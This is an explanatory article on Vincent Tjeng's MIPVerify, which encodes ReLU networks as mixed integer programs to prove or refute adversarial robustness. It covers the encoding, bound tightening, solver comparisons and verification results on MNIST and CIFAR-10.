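# Vincent Tjeng and MIPVerify: exact verification of neural network robustness

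## Who Vincent Tjeng is and what it means to verify a network

Vincent Tjeng is a computer scientist who wrote MIPVerify, a program that decides whether any small change to an input can make a neural network misclassify it. He wrote it as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), working with fellow student Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), they restated the question as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, so that an off-the-shelf solver can answer it. The code is public as MIPVerify.jl, a package for the programming language Julia. For a given input, according to the documentation, it returns either the closest altered version that the network misclassifies or a proof that no such version exists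 within a bounded family of changes.

Tjeng earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT in 2017 and a Master of Engineering in 2018. Tedrake supervised his master's thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks with mixed integer programming* (Tjeng, 2018), which has the same title as the paper. The paper appeared in 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Tjeng then went to Cruise, a self-driving-car company. The alumni page of Tedrake's group, MIT CSAIL's *Group Members*, still lists him at Cruise, but that entry is out of date. He writes on his own web page, *More About Me*, that he is at Google DeepMind, after more than two years at Cruise building simulation infrastructure. He does not give a date for the move or describe his current work.

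### Why attacks were not enough

In 2017 researchers mostly judged a network's robustness by attacking it. An attack starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and follows the gradient of the network's error, adjusting the pixels to make a wrong answer more likely. If this search finds an image that the network misclassifies, that image proves the network can be fooled. A failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists, because it may have stopped at a local optimum and missed one nearby.

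Defences that did well on this test kept failing later. Tjeng and colleagues cite two bodies of work that broke several of them at once. In one, the attackers wrote a new error function for each defence. In the other, they got around "obfuscated gradients", where a defence hides the slope that attacks follow but does not remove the vulnerable images. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the altered images that an attack finds, had the same weakness, because networks trained against a weak attack remained vulnerable to stronger ones. The damage an attack does is only a lower bound on the worst possible damage, so reducing it need not reduce the worst case. A proof of robustness would avoid this problem because it would not depend on the attacker's skill.

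### The question for a single image

One example is a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The output is ten scores, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score. Layers of units connect the input to the output. Each unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights and passes the sum x through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), meaning x when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear except for the kink at zero in each ReLU, and the method relies on this.

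Now fix an image of a 7 and a limit on how far anyone may alter it. Under an l∞ bound of ε = 0.1, no single pixel may change by more than 0.1, though all 784 may change at once. A pixel at 0.5 may end up anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, while a pixel at 0.95 can only rise to 1, since the result must still be a valid image. The network is robust at this image if, for every allowed altered image x′ and every digit j other than 7,

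f₇(x′) > fⱼ(x′),

where fⱼ is the score for digit j. An allowed x′ that some other digit wins is an adversarial example.

This gives two measures of robustness. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. The remaining share is the adversarial error, which includes images the network misclassifies even when they are unchanged. Minimum adversarial distortion is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, with no fixed limit on the change. If it is 0.13 for our 7, the image is robust at ε = 0.1 and vulnerable at ε = 0.15. A tool that answers the yes-or-no question can also find this number with a binary search over ε. Tjeng and colleagues note that adversarial accuracy is informative about robustness only if the chosen limit is meaningful, and minimum distortion only if the distance used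 tracks what people see as similar.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares an input robust when it is not. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "don't know" would be sound. Verifiers differ in how often they give a definite answer.

An incomplete verifier reasons about a simplified set of outputs that contains all the real ones and some impossible ones besides. If even this larger set holds no misclassification, the image is robust. If it does hold one, the misclassification may be among the impossible outputs, and the verifier cannot tell. A toy case shows how this happens. Suppose the lead of the correct digit over its rival is

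1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

where x can be anything from −1 to 1. Only one of the two ReLUs can be on at a time, so together they never exceed 1 and the lead never falls below 0.5. The network is robust. But a verifier that bounds each unit separately has to allow for both reaching 1 together, arrives at a worst case of −0.5, and leaves the image undecided.

A complete verifier considers only outputs the network can actually produce. Given enough time, it either proves the image robust or produces an adversarial example. In the toy case, it can split the problem at the kink. The lead is 1.5 − x when x is positive and 1.5 + x when x is negative. Both are at least 0.5 over their range, which completes the proof. Two cases are enough here because both units depend on the sign of the same x, but a network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases, so splitting can take a long time.

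A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every input only if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete verifier and settles only some of the inputs. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, their verifier settled every test image when it used the commercial solver Gurobi, and the adversarial error was 4.38%. With the free solver GLPK, it ran out of time on almost 4% of the images. That run could only show that the error was between 3.50%, the share of images for which it had found an adversarial example, and 7.30%, which adds the undecided images. The user of a complete verifier can still settle more images by raising the time limit, whereas more time doesn't help an incomplete verifier that has finished with an image and left it undecided.

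Complete verifiers are therefore most useful for images where attacks find no adversarial example but incomplete verifiers can't prove that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues lose little time by using a complete verifier on the easier images too. Their program first solves the same linear program as Zico Kolter and Eric Wong's incomplete verifier, so it quickly certifies whatever that verifier certifies.

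### The verifiers of 2017

When Tjeng began, the best-known complete verifier was Reluplex, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017). They proved that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no method should be expected to perform well in the worst case. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which determines whether a set of formulas about numbers can all hold at once. It extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear problems. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and lets the pair temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the broken pairs one by one, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when repair is not enough. In practice,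 it could ignore many units altogether.

The Reluplex paper tested the method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took in a few sensor readings about the aircraft and any nearby intruder. Reluplex proved, for instance, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. These networks were about ten times larger than any verified before, though still much smaller than networks that process images.

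Other groups had encoded networks as mixed integer linear programs (MILPs) before Tjeng did. In these programs the constraints are linear, and a 0-or-1 variable records whether each ReLU is on. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used such an encoding to check reachability, meaning whether any input from a given set can lead to a given output. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the largest total change, summed over all pixels, that can never push the right class out of the top k. This single number describes the whole network, covering every possible input and not just the images in a test set. But if some image scores equally on all classes, no change is needed to upset the answer, and the bound can be zero. So they counted only inputs for which the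 winning class is at least α times as probable as any other, with α above 1, and in their experiments they set k to 2.

Much of Tjeng and colleagues' paper is about speed. For each ReLU, their encoding needs a constant M at least as large as any value the unit can take, and the solver becomes much slower when M is far larger than necessary. They computed smaller constants by passing the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, and ran the search on many processor cores in parallel. Their shortcuts made verification about 100 times faster than a plain MILP encoding. They group their method with those of Dutta and colleagues and of Fischetti and Jo. Fischetti and Jo bounded each unit by solving a full integer program, which gives the tightest possible range but can take exponential time in the deeper layers.

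Katz and colleagues had tried the obvious encodings and reported that the number of cases exploded in practice as well as in theory, with mixed integer programs behaving much like logic solvers. Tjeng and colleagues also found that a naive MILP verifier is slow, since solve times rose by several orders of magnitude when they switched off their own improvements. Their contribution was to find out how much of this slowness could be avoided, chiefly by computing better bounds on each unit before the search begins. By their count, the largest MNIST classifier handled by any earlier complete verifier had 200 units.

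### How the claims grew

The first version of the paper, from November 2017, was more modest than the conference version. Tjeng and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would turn an image into a chosen wrong digit, measured as the total change over all pixels. They tried ten images with nine wrong digits each, or 90 problems per network. On the harder of their two networks, the median problem took about 19 minutes and the slowest took almost 11 hours.

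They also studied blurring, which later versions of the paper moved away from. A blur has 24 free numbers, compared with 784 for a pixel-by-pixel change, and the median solve time on the same network fell to 4.9 seconds. In their sample, every image of a 1 had a blurred version that one network classified as an 8, but only one of the fifty 8s had a blurred version that it classified as a 1. A few images were provably safe against every blur, although nobody had trained the networks to resist blurring. They based their claim to novelty at this stage on those images, because they believed they were the first to show provably robust inputs with a method that would identify every such input.

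By the time of his 2018 thesis, Tjeng had shifted his emphasis to the l∞ bound and to scale. He claimed a speed-up of two to three orders of magnitude over the state of the art, and the first exact adversarial accuracy for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. He also claimed to handle convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with an order of magnitude more ReLUs than any previous complete verifier had handled. The largest network in the paper's draft from this period had more than 4,000 units.

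The conference version of *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019) added CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and residual networks, a deeper design with shortcut connections between layers. It also raised the claimed increase in network size from "an order of magnitude" to "several orders of magnitude", based on a network with over 100,000 ReLUs. That figure is correct but makes the method look a little better than it is. For an average image, the verifier could show in advance that all but about 1,900 of the network's 107,496 units were always on or always off, so only those 1,900 could force it to split cases. The claimed speed-up was one order of magnitude in November 2017 and two to three in the thesis, and the conference version kept the thesis's figure.

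### What Tjeng has said in public

Tjeng's fullest public remarks are in MIT News' *How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough*, published in the week of the 2019 conference. He says there that when the method finds no adversarial example, the result is a "guarantee that we searched across the whole space of allowable modifications". The guarantee covers only modifications within the limit the user has set. Tjeng does not appear to have spoken publicly about wider AI risk or AI governance.

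Tjeng also says the proven share of test images is worth knowing because the larger it is, the better the network should perform on altered inputs. This expectation is reasonable, but it goes beyond the proofs, each of which covers only one test image and the images close to it. Applying the percentage to new images requires assuming that they resemble the test set, as it does for ordinary accuracy.

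The MIT News article simplifies both the method and the speed-up. The verifier describes the whole set of allowed images by a few inequalities and rules out large regions of it at once. MIT News writes that the technique "checks all possible modifications to each pixel", which could suggest that it tries the altered images one at a time. No computer could do that, because even with only three settings per pixel, a 784-pixel image has about 10³⁷⁴ variants, and real pixel values vary continuously. The article also gives the speed-up as three orders of magnitude over similar techniques. Tjeng and his coauthors report two to three orders of magnitude over one rival, Reluplex, on one task, finding minimum adversarial distortions.

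MIT News also interviewed an outside user of the method, Matthias Hein, a professor of mathematics and computer science at Saarland University. He said that proofs matter because "almost all [traditional] defense mechanisms could be broken again". His group had used the exact verifier to confirm that its own networks were robust. He said the group's training had made those networks possible to verify, compared with normal training.

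## How a robustness question becomes a mixed integer program

A linear program is the problem of finding the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as 3p + 2q ≤ 12. A mixed integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. In Tjeng's encoding, those variables can only be 0 or 1, and most of them indicate whether a ReLU's input is above or below zero. The whole-number requirement makes the problem much harder, because in the worst case the solver has to try every combination of 0s and 1s.

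The linear relaxation lets each 0-or-1 variable take any value between 0 and 1. Every feasible solution of the MILP is also feasible for the relaxation, so the relaxation's minimum is never above the true minimum. A solver can therefore get a guaranteed lower bound by solving one linear program.

Branch and bound uses these lower bounds to skip most of the combinations. The solver starts with the relaxation of the whole problem. If every 0-or-1 variable comes out as 0 or 1, the answer is exact and the search ends. Otherwise the solver picks a variable with a fractional value and makes two subproblems, or nodes, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1. It solves the relaxation of each node and splits again if needed. It discards a node if the relaxation there has no solution, or if the lower bound there is no better than the best whole-number solution so far. When no nodes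 remain, that best solution is optimal, or, if the solver never found one, the problem has no solution.

### The two questions

Tjeng and colleagues write the yes-or-no question as a feasibility problem, which asks only whether a solution exists. For an image x with true label λ, the solver looks for an altered image x′ such that

x′ is allowed and valid, and f_λ(x′) < max f_μ(x′) over all labels μ other than λ.

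If no such x′ exists, the network is robust at x. The l∞ bound can be written as two linear constraints per pixel, −ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 keeps the image valid.

The second problem is to find the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest distance between x and a valid x′ that the network gives a label other than λ. For the l∞ distance, the encoding adds one variable t and requires t ≥ x′ᵢ − xᵢ and t ≥ xᵢ − x′ᵢ for every pixel, and the solver minimises t. The l1 distance, the total change over all pixels, needs one such variable per pixel, and the solver minimises their sum. Both encodings keep the problem linear and add no integer variables. The l2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the objective becomes quadratic and only some solvers can handle it. On a small example network in MIPVerify's in-depth tutorial, the same search took 43 seconds for l∞,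 56 for l1 and 815 for l2.

The network must also consist of linear pieces. Fully connected layers, convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear. ReLUs and maximum pooling are piecewise linear, so they need extra constraints. A smooth curve such as the sigmoid has no exact encoding of this kind.

### Encoding one ReLU

Take a single unit with output y = max(x, 0), where x now stands for the sum going into the unit. Suppose the verifier already knows that x lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng and colleagues replace the ReLU with these constraints:

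- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≥ 0
- a ∈ {0, 1}

With a = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. Then y ≥ x requires x ≤ 0, so the unit is off. The remaining constraint, y ≤ x − l, reduces to x ≥ l, which we already know.

With a = 1, the constraint y ≤ x − l(1 − a) becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x, this forces y = x. Then y ≥ 0 requires x ≥ 0, so the unit is on, and y ≤ u only repeats the upper bound. At x = 0, both values of a give y = 0.

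In the relaxation, a may be a fraction, and the possible pairs (x, y) fill a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper edge is

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For one unit considered alone, this relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains the whole ReLU curve between l and u. Later encodings add constraints that can tighten it further when x is a weighted sum of other bounded variables.

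The size of the triangle depends on l and u. Several earlier encodings, including those of Cheng and colleagues and of Lomuscio and Maganti, used −M and M as the bounds, where M is the larger of −l and u. Suppose a unit's input lies between −0.1 and 5. At x = 0 the true output is 0, and the triangle with separate bounds allows values up to about 0.1. With M = 5, the relaxation allows values up to 2.5, and this slack carries into every later layer.

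### Stable units and labels that cannot win

If l ≥ 0, the unit is on for every allowed change and y = x. If u ≤ 0, it is off for every allowed change and y = 0. Either way, the ReLU is stable. One linear equation describes it exactly, so the MILP needs no 0-or-1 variable for it, and the search only has to split the unstable ReLUs. The same unit may be stable for one image of a handwritten 7 and unstable for another, and increasing ε can only make more units unstable.

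The maximum over the rival labels' scores needs 0-or-1 variables too. Tjeng and colleagues first remove the labels that cannot have the highest score. For example, if the score for the digit 3 can never exceed 1.0 and the score for 9 never falls below 1.2, the program can leave out 3. Each remaining rival gets one variable, and exactly one of these variables equals 1, marking the label with the maximum score. If the true label's lowest possible score is higher than every rival's highest, all the rivals are removed and the image is proven robust without any search.

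### A worked example

Consider a network with one input, x = 0.5, and a limit of ε = 0.1, so the altered input can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. There are three hidden units:

| Unit | Sum going in | Range of the sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1) | 2x − 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | unstable |
| h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x) | 1 − 2x | −0.2 to 0.2 | unstable |
| h₃ = max(0, x + 1) | x + 1 | 1.4 to 1.6 | stable, always on |

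The margin of the true label over its only rival is

2·h₃ − h₁ + h₂ − 2.95,

and the network is robust here if the margin stays above zero.

Interval arithmetic takes the worst value of each unit separately. With h₃ at 1.4, h₁ at 0.2 and h₂ at 0, the result is 2.8 − 0.2 + 0 − 2.95 = −0.35. No real input produces this combination, because h₃ is lowest at x = 0.4 and h₁ is highest at x = 0.6. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the units sharing an input, so it can't certify the network.

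The linear relaxation keeps the shared x. Since h₃ is stable, it equals x + 1 exactly. The upper edge of the triangle for h₁ is 0.2(2x − 1 + 0.2)/0.4, which simplifies to x − 0.4. The lowest value allowed for h₂ is max(0, 1 − 2x). Putting these together, the margin is at least

2(x + 1) − (x − 0.4) + max(0, 1 − 2x) − 2.95 = x − 0.55 + max(0, 1 − 2x).

This is smallest at x = 0.5, where it equals −0.05. That is much closer to zero than −0.35 but still negative, so the relaxation doesn't certify the network either. At that point the relaxation sets h₁ to 0.1 and its a to 0.5, although the real h₁ is zero there.

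So the solver splits on h₁. With the unit off, h₁ = 0 and x ≤ 0.5. Since h₂ is at least 1 − 2x, the margin is at least 2(x + 1) + (1 − 2x) − 2.95 = 0.05. With the unit on, h₁ = 2x − 1 and x ≥ 0.5. Since h₂ is at least 0, the margin is at least 2(x + 1) − (2x − 1) − 2.95 = 0.05. Both nodes have a positive lower bound, so the proof is complete. It took two cases instead of four because the solver didn't have to split on h₂. The real margin is 0.05 at every input from 0.4 to 0.6.

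### Tightening the bounds

Everything above takes l and u as given, but a verifier has to compute them for each unit before the search starts. Tjeng and colleagues use two procedures. The first, interval arithmetic, works forward one layer at a time. To get the highest possible sum going into a unit, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of the unit feeding it and each negative weight by the lower bound, then adds the products and the unit's constant. This takes only a few matrix operations. It is exact for the first layer under an l∞ bound, because the pixels vary independently, but the ranges grow too wide in deeper layers.

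The slower procedure solves two linear programs for each unit, one to maximise the sum going into the unit and one to minimise it, subject to the relaxed constraints of all the earlier layers. A third option keeps the integer constraints and solves a full MILP for each bound, as Fischetti and Jo did. Tjeng and colleagues point out that if the solver stops early, its best proved bound is still valid, though it may be loose. Cheng and colleagues had asserted that stopping early leaves nothing useful.

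They save time by noticing that a better bound is sometimes worthless. If interval arithmetic puts a unit's input between 0.3 and 9, the unit is always on and the program writes y = x. Narrowing the range to between 1 and 4 would not change that equation. Their method, progressive bounds tightening, therefore works as follows:

1. Compute the upper bound by interval arithmetic. If it is zero or less, the unit is always off, so stop.
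2. Compute the lower bound by interval arithmetic. If it is zero or more, the unit is always on, so stop.
3. If the sign is still undecided, repeat both steps with linear programs.

A unit whose interval range is −0.5 to 3 goes on to the linear programs. If they tighten the range to 0.1 to 2, the unit no longer needs a 0-or-1 variable. If they tighten it only to −0.2 to 2, the unit stays unstable, but its triangle is smaller. Similarly, the program stops refining the bounds on a label's final score once it's clear that the score can't be the highest.

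### What each shortcut saved

None of the four earlier MILP verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues could not compare speeds with them directly. They switched off their own optimisations one at a time instead. They tested on a convolutional MNIST network trained by Kolter and Wong's method, with ε = 0.1. Times are averages per test image.

| Optimisation removed | Computing bounds | Main search | Total | Mean nodes | Timed out |
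|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Restricted input domain | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Asymmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Without progressive tightening, MIPVerify went straight to linear programs for every bound. The search explored the same number of nodes, but computing the bounds took twice as long.

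With the restricted input domain, the program computed bounds only for images within ε of the one under test. Without it, the program computed bounds that hold for every possible image and imposed the ε limit afterwards. These bounds can be reused, so the 57.96 seconds excludes the one-off 3,593 seconds spent computing them, or about 0.36 seconds per image over the 10,000 test images. But the search took about 700 times as long as with the restricted domain, because far fewer units were provably stable.

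Replacing the separate l and u with a single M caused by far the largest slowdown, making verification about 1,300 times slower. Almost all the extra time went into computing bounds, probably because the linear programs for each layer rely on the relaxed ReLUs of the layers before it, so loose relaxations in early layers make all the later computation harder.

From these results, Tjeng and colleagues expect their verifier to be several orders of magnitude faster than the three that used a single M, and at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's, which used separate bounds but not the restricted domain. This evidence is indirect, since the other verifiers may have had features that made them faster. It also comes from one network, which training had already made easy to verify. With every technique switched on, the median image needed no splitting.

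### MIPVerify.jl in use

The user of MIPVerify.jl supplies the weights of a trained network, an image, one or more target labels and a solver. The *Single Image* documentation lists optional settings, including the family of allowed changes, the distance to minimise and how much effort to put into computing bounds. By default the program looks for the closest adversarial example, but it can also look for the "worst" one, where the target label's lead is largest.

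The example in MIPVerify's *Quickstart* is a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 ReLUs, and ten outputs. The tutorial first checks that the network classifies 96.95% of the test images correctly, because users train their networks outside Julia and often make mistakes when copying the weights into it. It then takes the first test image, a 7, and searches for the closest image within an l∞ distance of 0.05 that the network labels as a 9.

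Bounds settled 34 of the 60 ReLUs, leaving 26 that each needed a 0-or-1 variable. The first relaxation gave a lower bound of only 0.0006 on the distance. The solver, Gurobi, raised this to 0.0057 with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. It then found an adversarial image at distance 0.0463 and later a closer one at 0.0461, and kept splitting the problem until the lower bound reached 0.0461. The search took 70 nodes and 2.5 seconds. The whole run took 55 seconds, including 34 on bounds for the second hidden layer.

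The closest adversarial example lies on the boundary between two labels, so their scores are essentially tied. In the quickstart, the scores for 7 and 9 on the altered image agree to 14 decimal places, with 7 still slightly ahead. MIPVerify counts such ties as successes by default. A user who wants a clear misclassification can set a margin by which the target label must win.

MIPVerify's in-depth tutorial varies the settings on the same image. With no limit on the change, all 60 ReLUs needed 0-or-1 variables, and the search visited at least 2,000 nodes to reach the same answer. With a limit of 0.03, the program proved in 0.6 seconds that no allowed change produces a 9. When the target was any label except 7, the minimum change was again 0.0461, so 9 is the easiest wrong digit to reach from this image. Turning it into an 8 takes a change of 0.104.

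Spending more time on bounds doesn't always make the whole run faster. With no limit on the change, a complete run took 52 seconds with interval arithmetic alone, 44 with linear programs and 360 with full MILPs, including about five minutes computing the bounds. Full MILPs are still the package's default, with a cap of 20 seconds on each. In the paper, Tjeng and colleagues used linear programs, but not full MILPs, to compute bounds.

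The program returns the altered image, the change to each pixel, the network's scores and a status code. MIPVerify's *Interpreting the output of find_adversarial_example* explains that the status is usually "optimal", but a run can also end at a time limit. After 10 seconds on the unlimited problem, Gurobi had found an adversarial image at distance 0.205, but its lower bound was still zero. It had shown that the network could be fooled, but had not established the smallest change that would fool it. The status code for the proof at 0.03 is "infeasible or unbounded". Since a distance can't fall below zero, the problem can't be unbounded, so the code means that no adversarial example exists within 0.03.

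Users who only need a yes or no can stop the solver sooner. In one run of the in-depth tutorial, Gurobi stopped once it had proved that no adversarial example lay within 0.02, when the closest adversarial image it had found was at 0.054. Gurobi's *Adversarial Machine Learning* page uses a formulation that maximises the wrong label's lead, and it likewise recommends stopping as soon as the solver finds a positive lead or proves that none exists. For whole test sets, MIPVerify's *Batch Processing* tools save each result and can rerun only the ambiguous cases.

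### Solvers then and now

MIPVerify doesn't solve the MILP itself. It builds the problem with JuMP, a Julia library for describing optimisation problems, and passes it to a separate solver. Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi 7.5.2 for their main results and compared it with two open-source solvers on the network from the ablation test:

| Solver | Mean time per image | Proved range for the adversarial error |
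|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 3.52 s | 4.38% exactly |
| Cbc | 18.92 s | 4.30% to 4.82% |
| GLPK | 35.78 s | 3.50% to 7.30% |

Cbc left some images undecided, but its range was narrower than the best earlier one for this network, which ran from 4.11%, the share of images on which the PGD attack succeeded, to 5.82%, the upper bound from Kolter and Wong's verifier. GLPK's lower bound was lower, and its upper bound higher, than those of either range. The encoding is therefore useful without a commercial licence, but only with a good enough solver.

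The quickstart recommends Gurobi, with Cbc as the fallback. MIPVerify's current documentation recommends Gurobi or HiGHS, a newer open-source solver, and says any other solver that works with JuMP can be used. Hall (2025), in *What's new in HiGHS, and thanks to JuMP for its support!*, reports that HiGHS solved 157 of 240 standard MILP problems, Cbc 107 and GLPK 23, while the fastest solver listed, COPT, solved 218. Hall is one of the developers of HiGHS, but the figures come from Hans Mittelmann's benchmarks. They suggest that HiGHS is a better free choice than Cbc, but they don't show how much faster it would verify a network, because the benchmarks cover general optimisation problems.

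The newest release in MIPVerify's repository listing is version 0.5.4. The listing includes separate branches with the code for the ablation tests. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, lists 273 commits to MIPVerify from six contributors. The package is free to use and modify under the MIT licence.

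## What was proved on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and training for easier proofs

The verifier's measured results date from 2018 and 2019. Tjeng and colleagues ran it on a virtual machine with 8 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and stopped the solver if it had not reached a result for an image within 1,200 seconds. Except for two tiny networks in a speed comparison, all the networks were trained with methods meant to make them robust. Most came from other research groups or their published code.

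One of these methods is adversarial training, here on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient. Another is certified training, in which an incomplete verifier computes an upper bound on the worst-case error and training lowers that bound. Kolter and Wong compute the bound with a linear program, while Raghunathan and colleagues use a semidefinite program, a different relaxation whose unknowns form a matrix.

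### Speed and tightness on small networks

The two tiny networks classify MNIST digits and have two and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, had already run Reluplex on them to find minimum adversarial distortions. Depending on which wrong digit they targeted, Reluplex took an average of between 38 seconds and 6 minutes per image on the two-layer network, and between 4.7 and 12.6 hours on the three-layer network. Reluplex had worked on aircraft networks of 300 ReLUs, but those had five inputs, compared with 784 here.

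Tjeng and colleagues based their claimed speed-up of roughly 100 to 1,000 times on these published times. They did not rerun Reluplex, which Weng and colleagues had limited to a single processor core. Using eight cores instead of one might account for a factor of about eight, so most of the speed-up must come from the method.

The exact distances also showed how loose the incomplete verifiers' bounds were. When the target was a randomly chosen wrong digit, the true minimum l∞ distortion on the two-layer network averaged 0.078, but the best incomplete verifier could guarantee only 0.032. On the three-layer network, the figures were 0.068 and 0.025. An attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.081 on both networks, which was closer to the exact distances than the verifiers' bounds were. The incomplete verifiers were very fast, though. Weng and colleagues' method came within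 7% of the best guarantee in a few milliseconds. Neither network had been trained with a verifier in mind, and incomplete verifiers do better on networks trained for them.

### Adversarial error on the two datasets

For the larger networks, Tjeng and colleagues measured adversarial error at a fixed ε. These are six of their eleven results:

| Network and training | ε | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Adversarial error proved by MIPVerify | Earlier upper bound |
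|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% exactly | 5.82% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% exactly | 62.49% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% | none |
| MNIST, 500 ReLUs, semidefinite | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% to 30.81% | 34.77% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% to 50.20% | 53.59% |
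| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% | 78.52% |

The lower end of each range is the share of images with a known adversarial example, and the upper end also counts the undecided images. "Exactly" means that no images were undecided.

In the first row, PGD produced a misclassification for 411 of the 10,000 test images, including those the network already got wrong. Kolter and Wong's verifier could not certify 582. That left 171 images whose robustness was unknown. MIPVerify found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for 27 of them and proved the other 144 robust.

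Five of the eleven results were exact, and a sixth, for a larger MNIST network, was one image short of exact. Checking the whole test set took about 10 hours for the first network in the table, roughly as long as training it on one graphics processor. In every case, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for more images than PGD did, and it lowered every existing upper bound.

### Why PGD misses some examples

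PGD starts from a random allowed image and succeeds only if following the gradient from there leads to an adversarial example. If an image's minimum distortion is 0.03 and ε is 0.1, adversarial examples may fill much of the allowed region, and many starting points will lead to one. If the minimum distortion is 0.099, they occupy only a small region at the edge.

Tjeng and colleagues tested this explanation on four networks of the same design, trained for ε from 0.1 to 0.4. They grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distortion and ran PGD once on each image. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distortion approached ε. More random starts would presumably have caught some of the missed images.

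PGD missed adversarial examples much more often at large ε. Among images that the network classified correctly but that had an adversarial example, PGD missed about 11% in the first row of the table and 43% in the second. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the limit. The network would then look robust when tested with PGD, even though it wasn't.

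### What "over 100,000 ReLUs" means

For the residual network in the last row, MIPVerify ran out of time on 0.31% of the images. But only about 1,900 of its 107,496 ReLUs were unstable on average, and about 89% were always on, so the network is close to linear around each image.

The network's training helps to explain this. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, who trained it, write in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) that their robustness penalty tends to over-regularise. Many weights become exactly zero, and much of the capacity goes unused even in large networks.

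The network also classifies poorly, mislabeling 72.93% of unaltered images, where guessing among the ten classes would mislabel 90%. Misclassified images need no verification, which left only 2,707 of the 10,000 to check. MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 436 of these, proved 2,240 robust and left 31 undecided. Those 31 are 0.31% of all the images but about 1.1% of the ones that needed verification, which is still low. The result shows that a large total number of ReLUs doesn't by itself prevent verification, but it doesn't show that the method could handle an accurate network of that size.

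By contrast, the network trained with semidefinite programming has only 500 ReLUs, yet MIPVerify took 312 seconds per image on average and left 1,645 images undecided. According to a footnote in the paper, Raghunathan and colleagues' incomplete verifier had certified 372 of the images on which MIPVerify timed out. Combining the two verifiers' certificates would lower the upper bound from 30.81% to about 27.1%. A complete verifier with a time limit can thus fail to decide images that an incomplete one certifies, particularly when the incomplete one uses a different relaxation.

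### What predicts verification time

Tjeng and colleagues attribute these differences to the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of rival labels that the bounds rule out before the search begins. The table is sorted by the number of unstable ReLUs. The MNIST results are for ε = 0.1.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels ruled out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
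| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, 500 ReLUs, semidefinite | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

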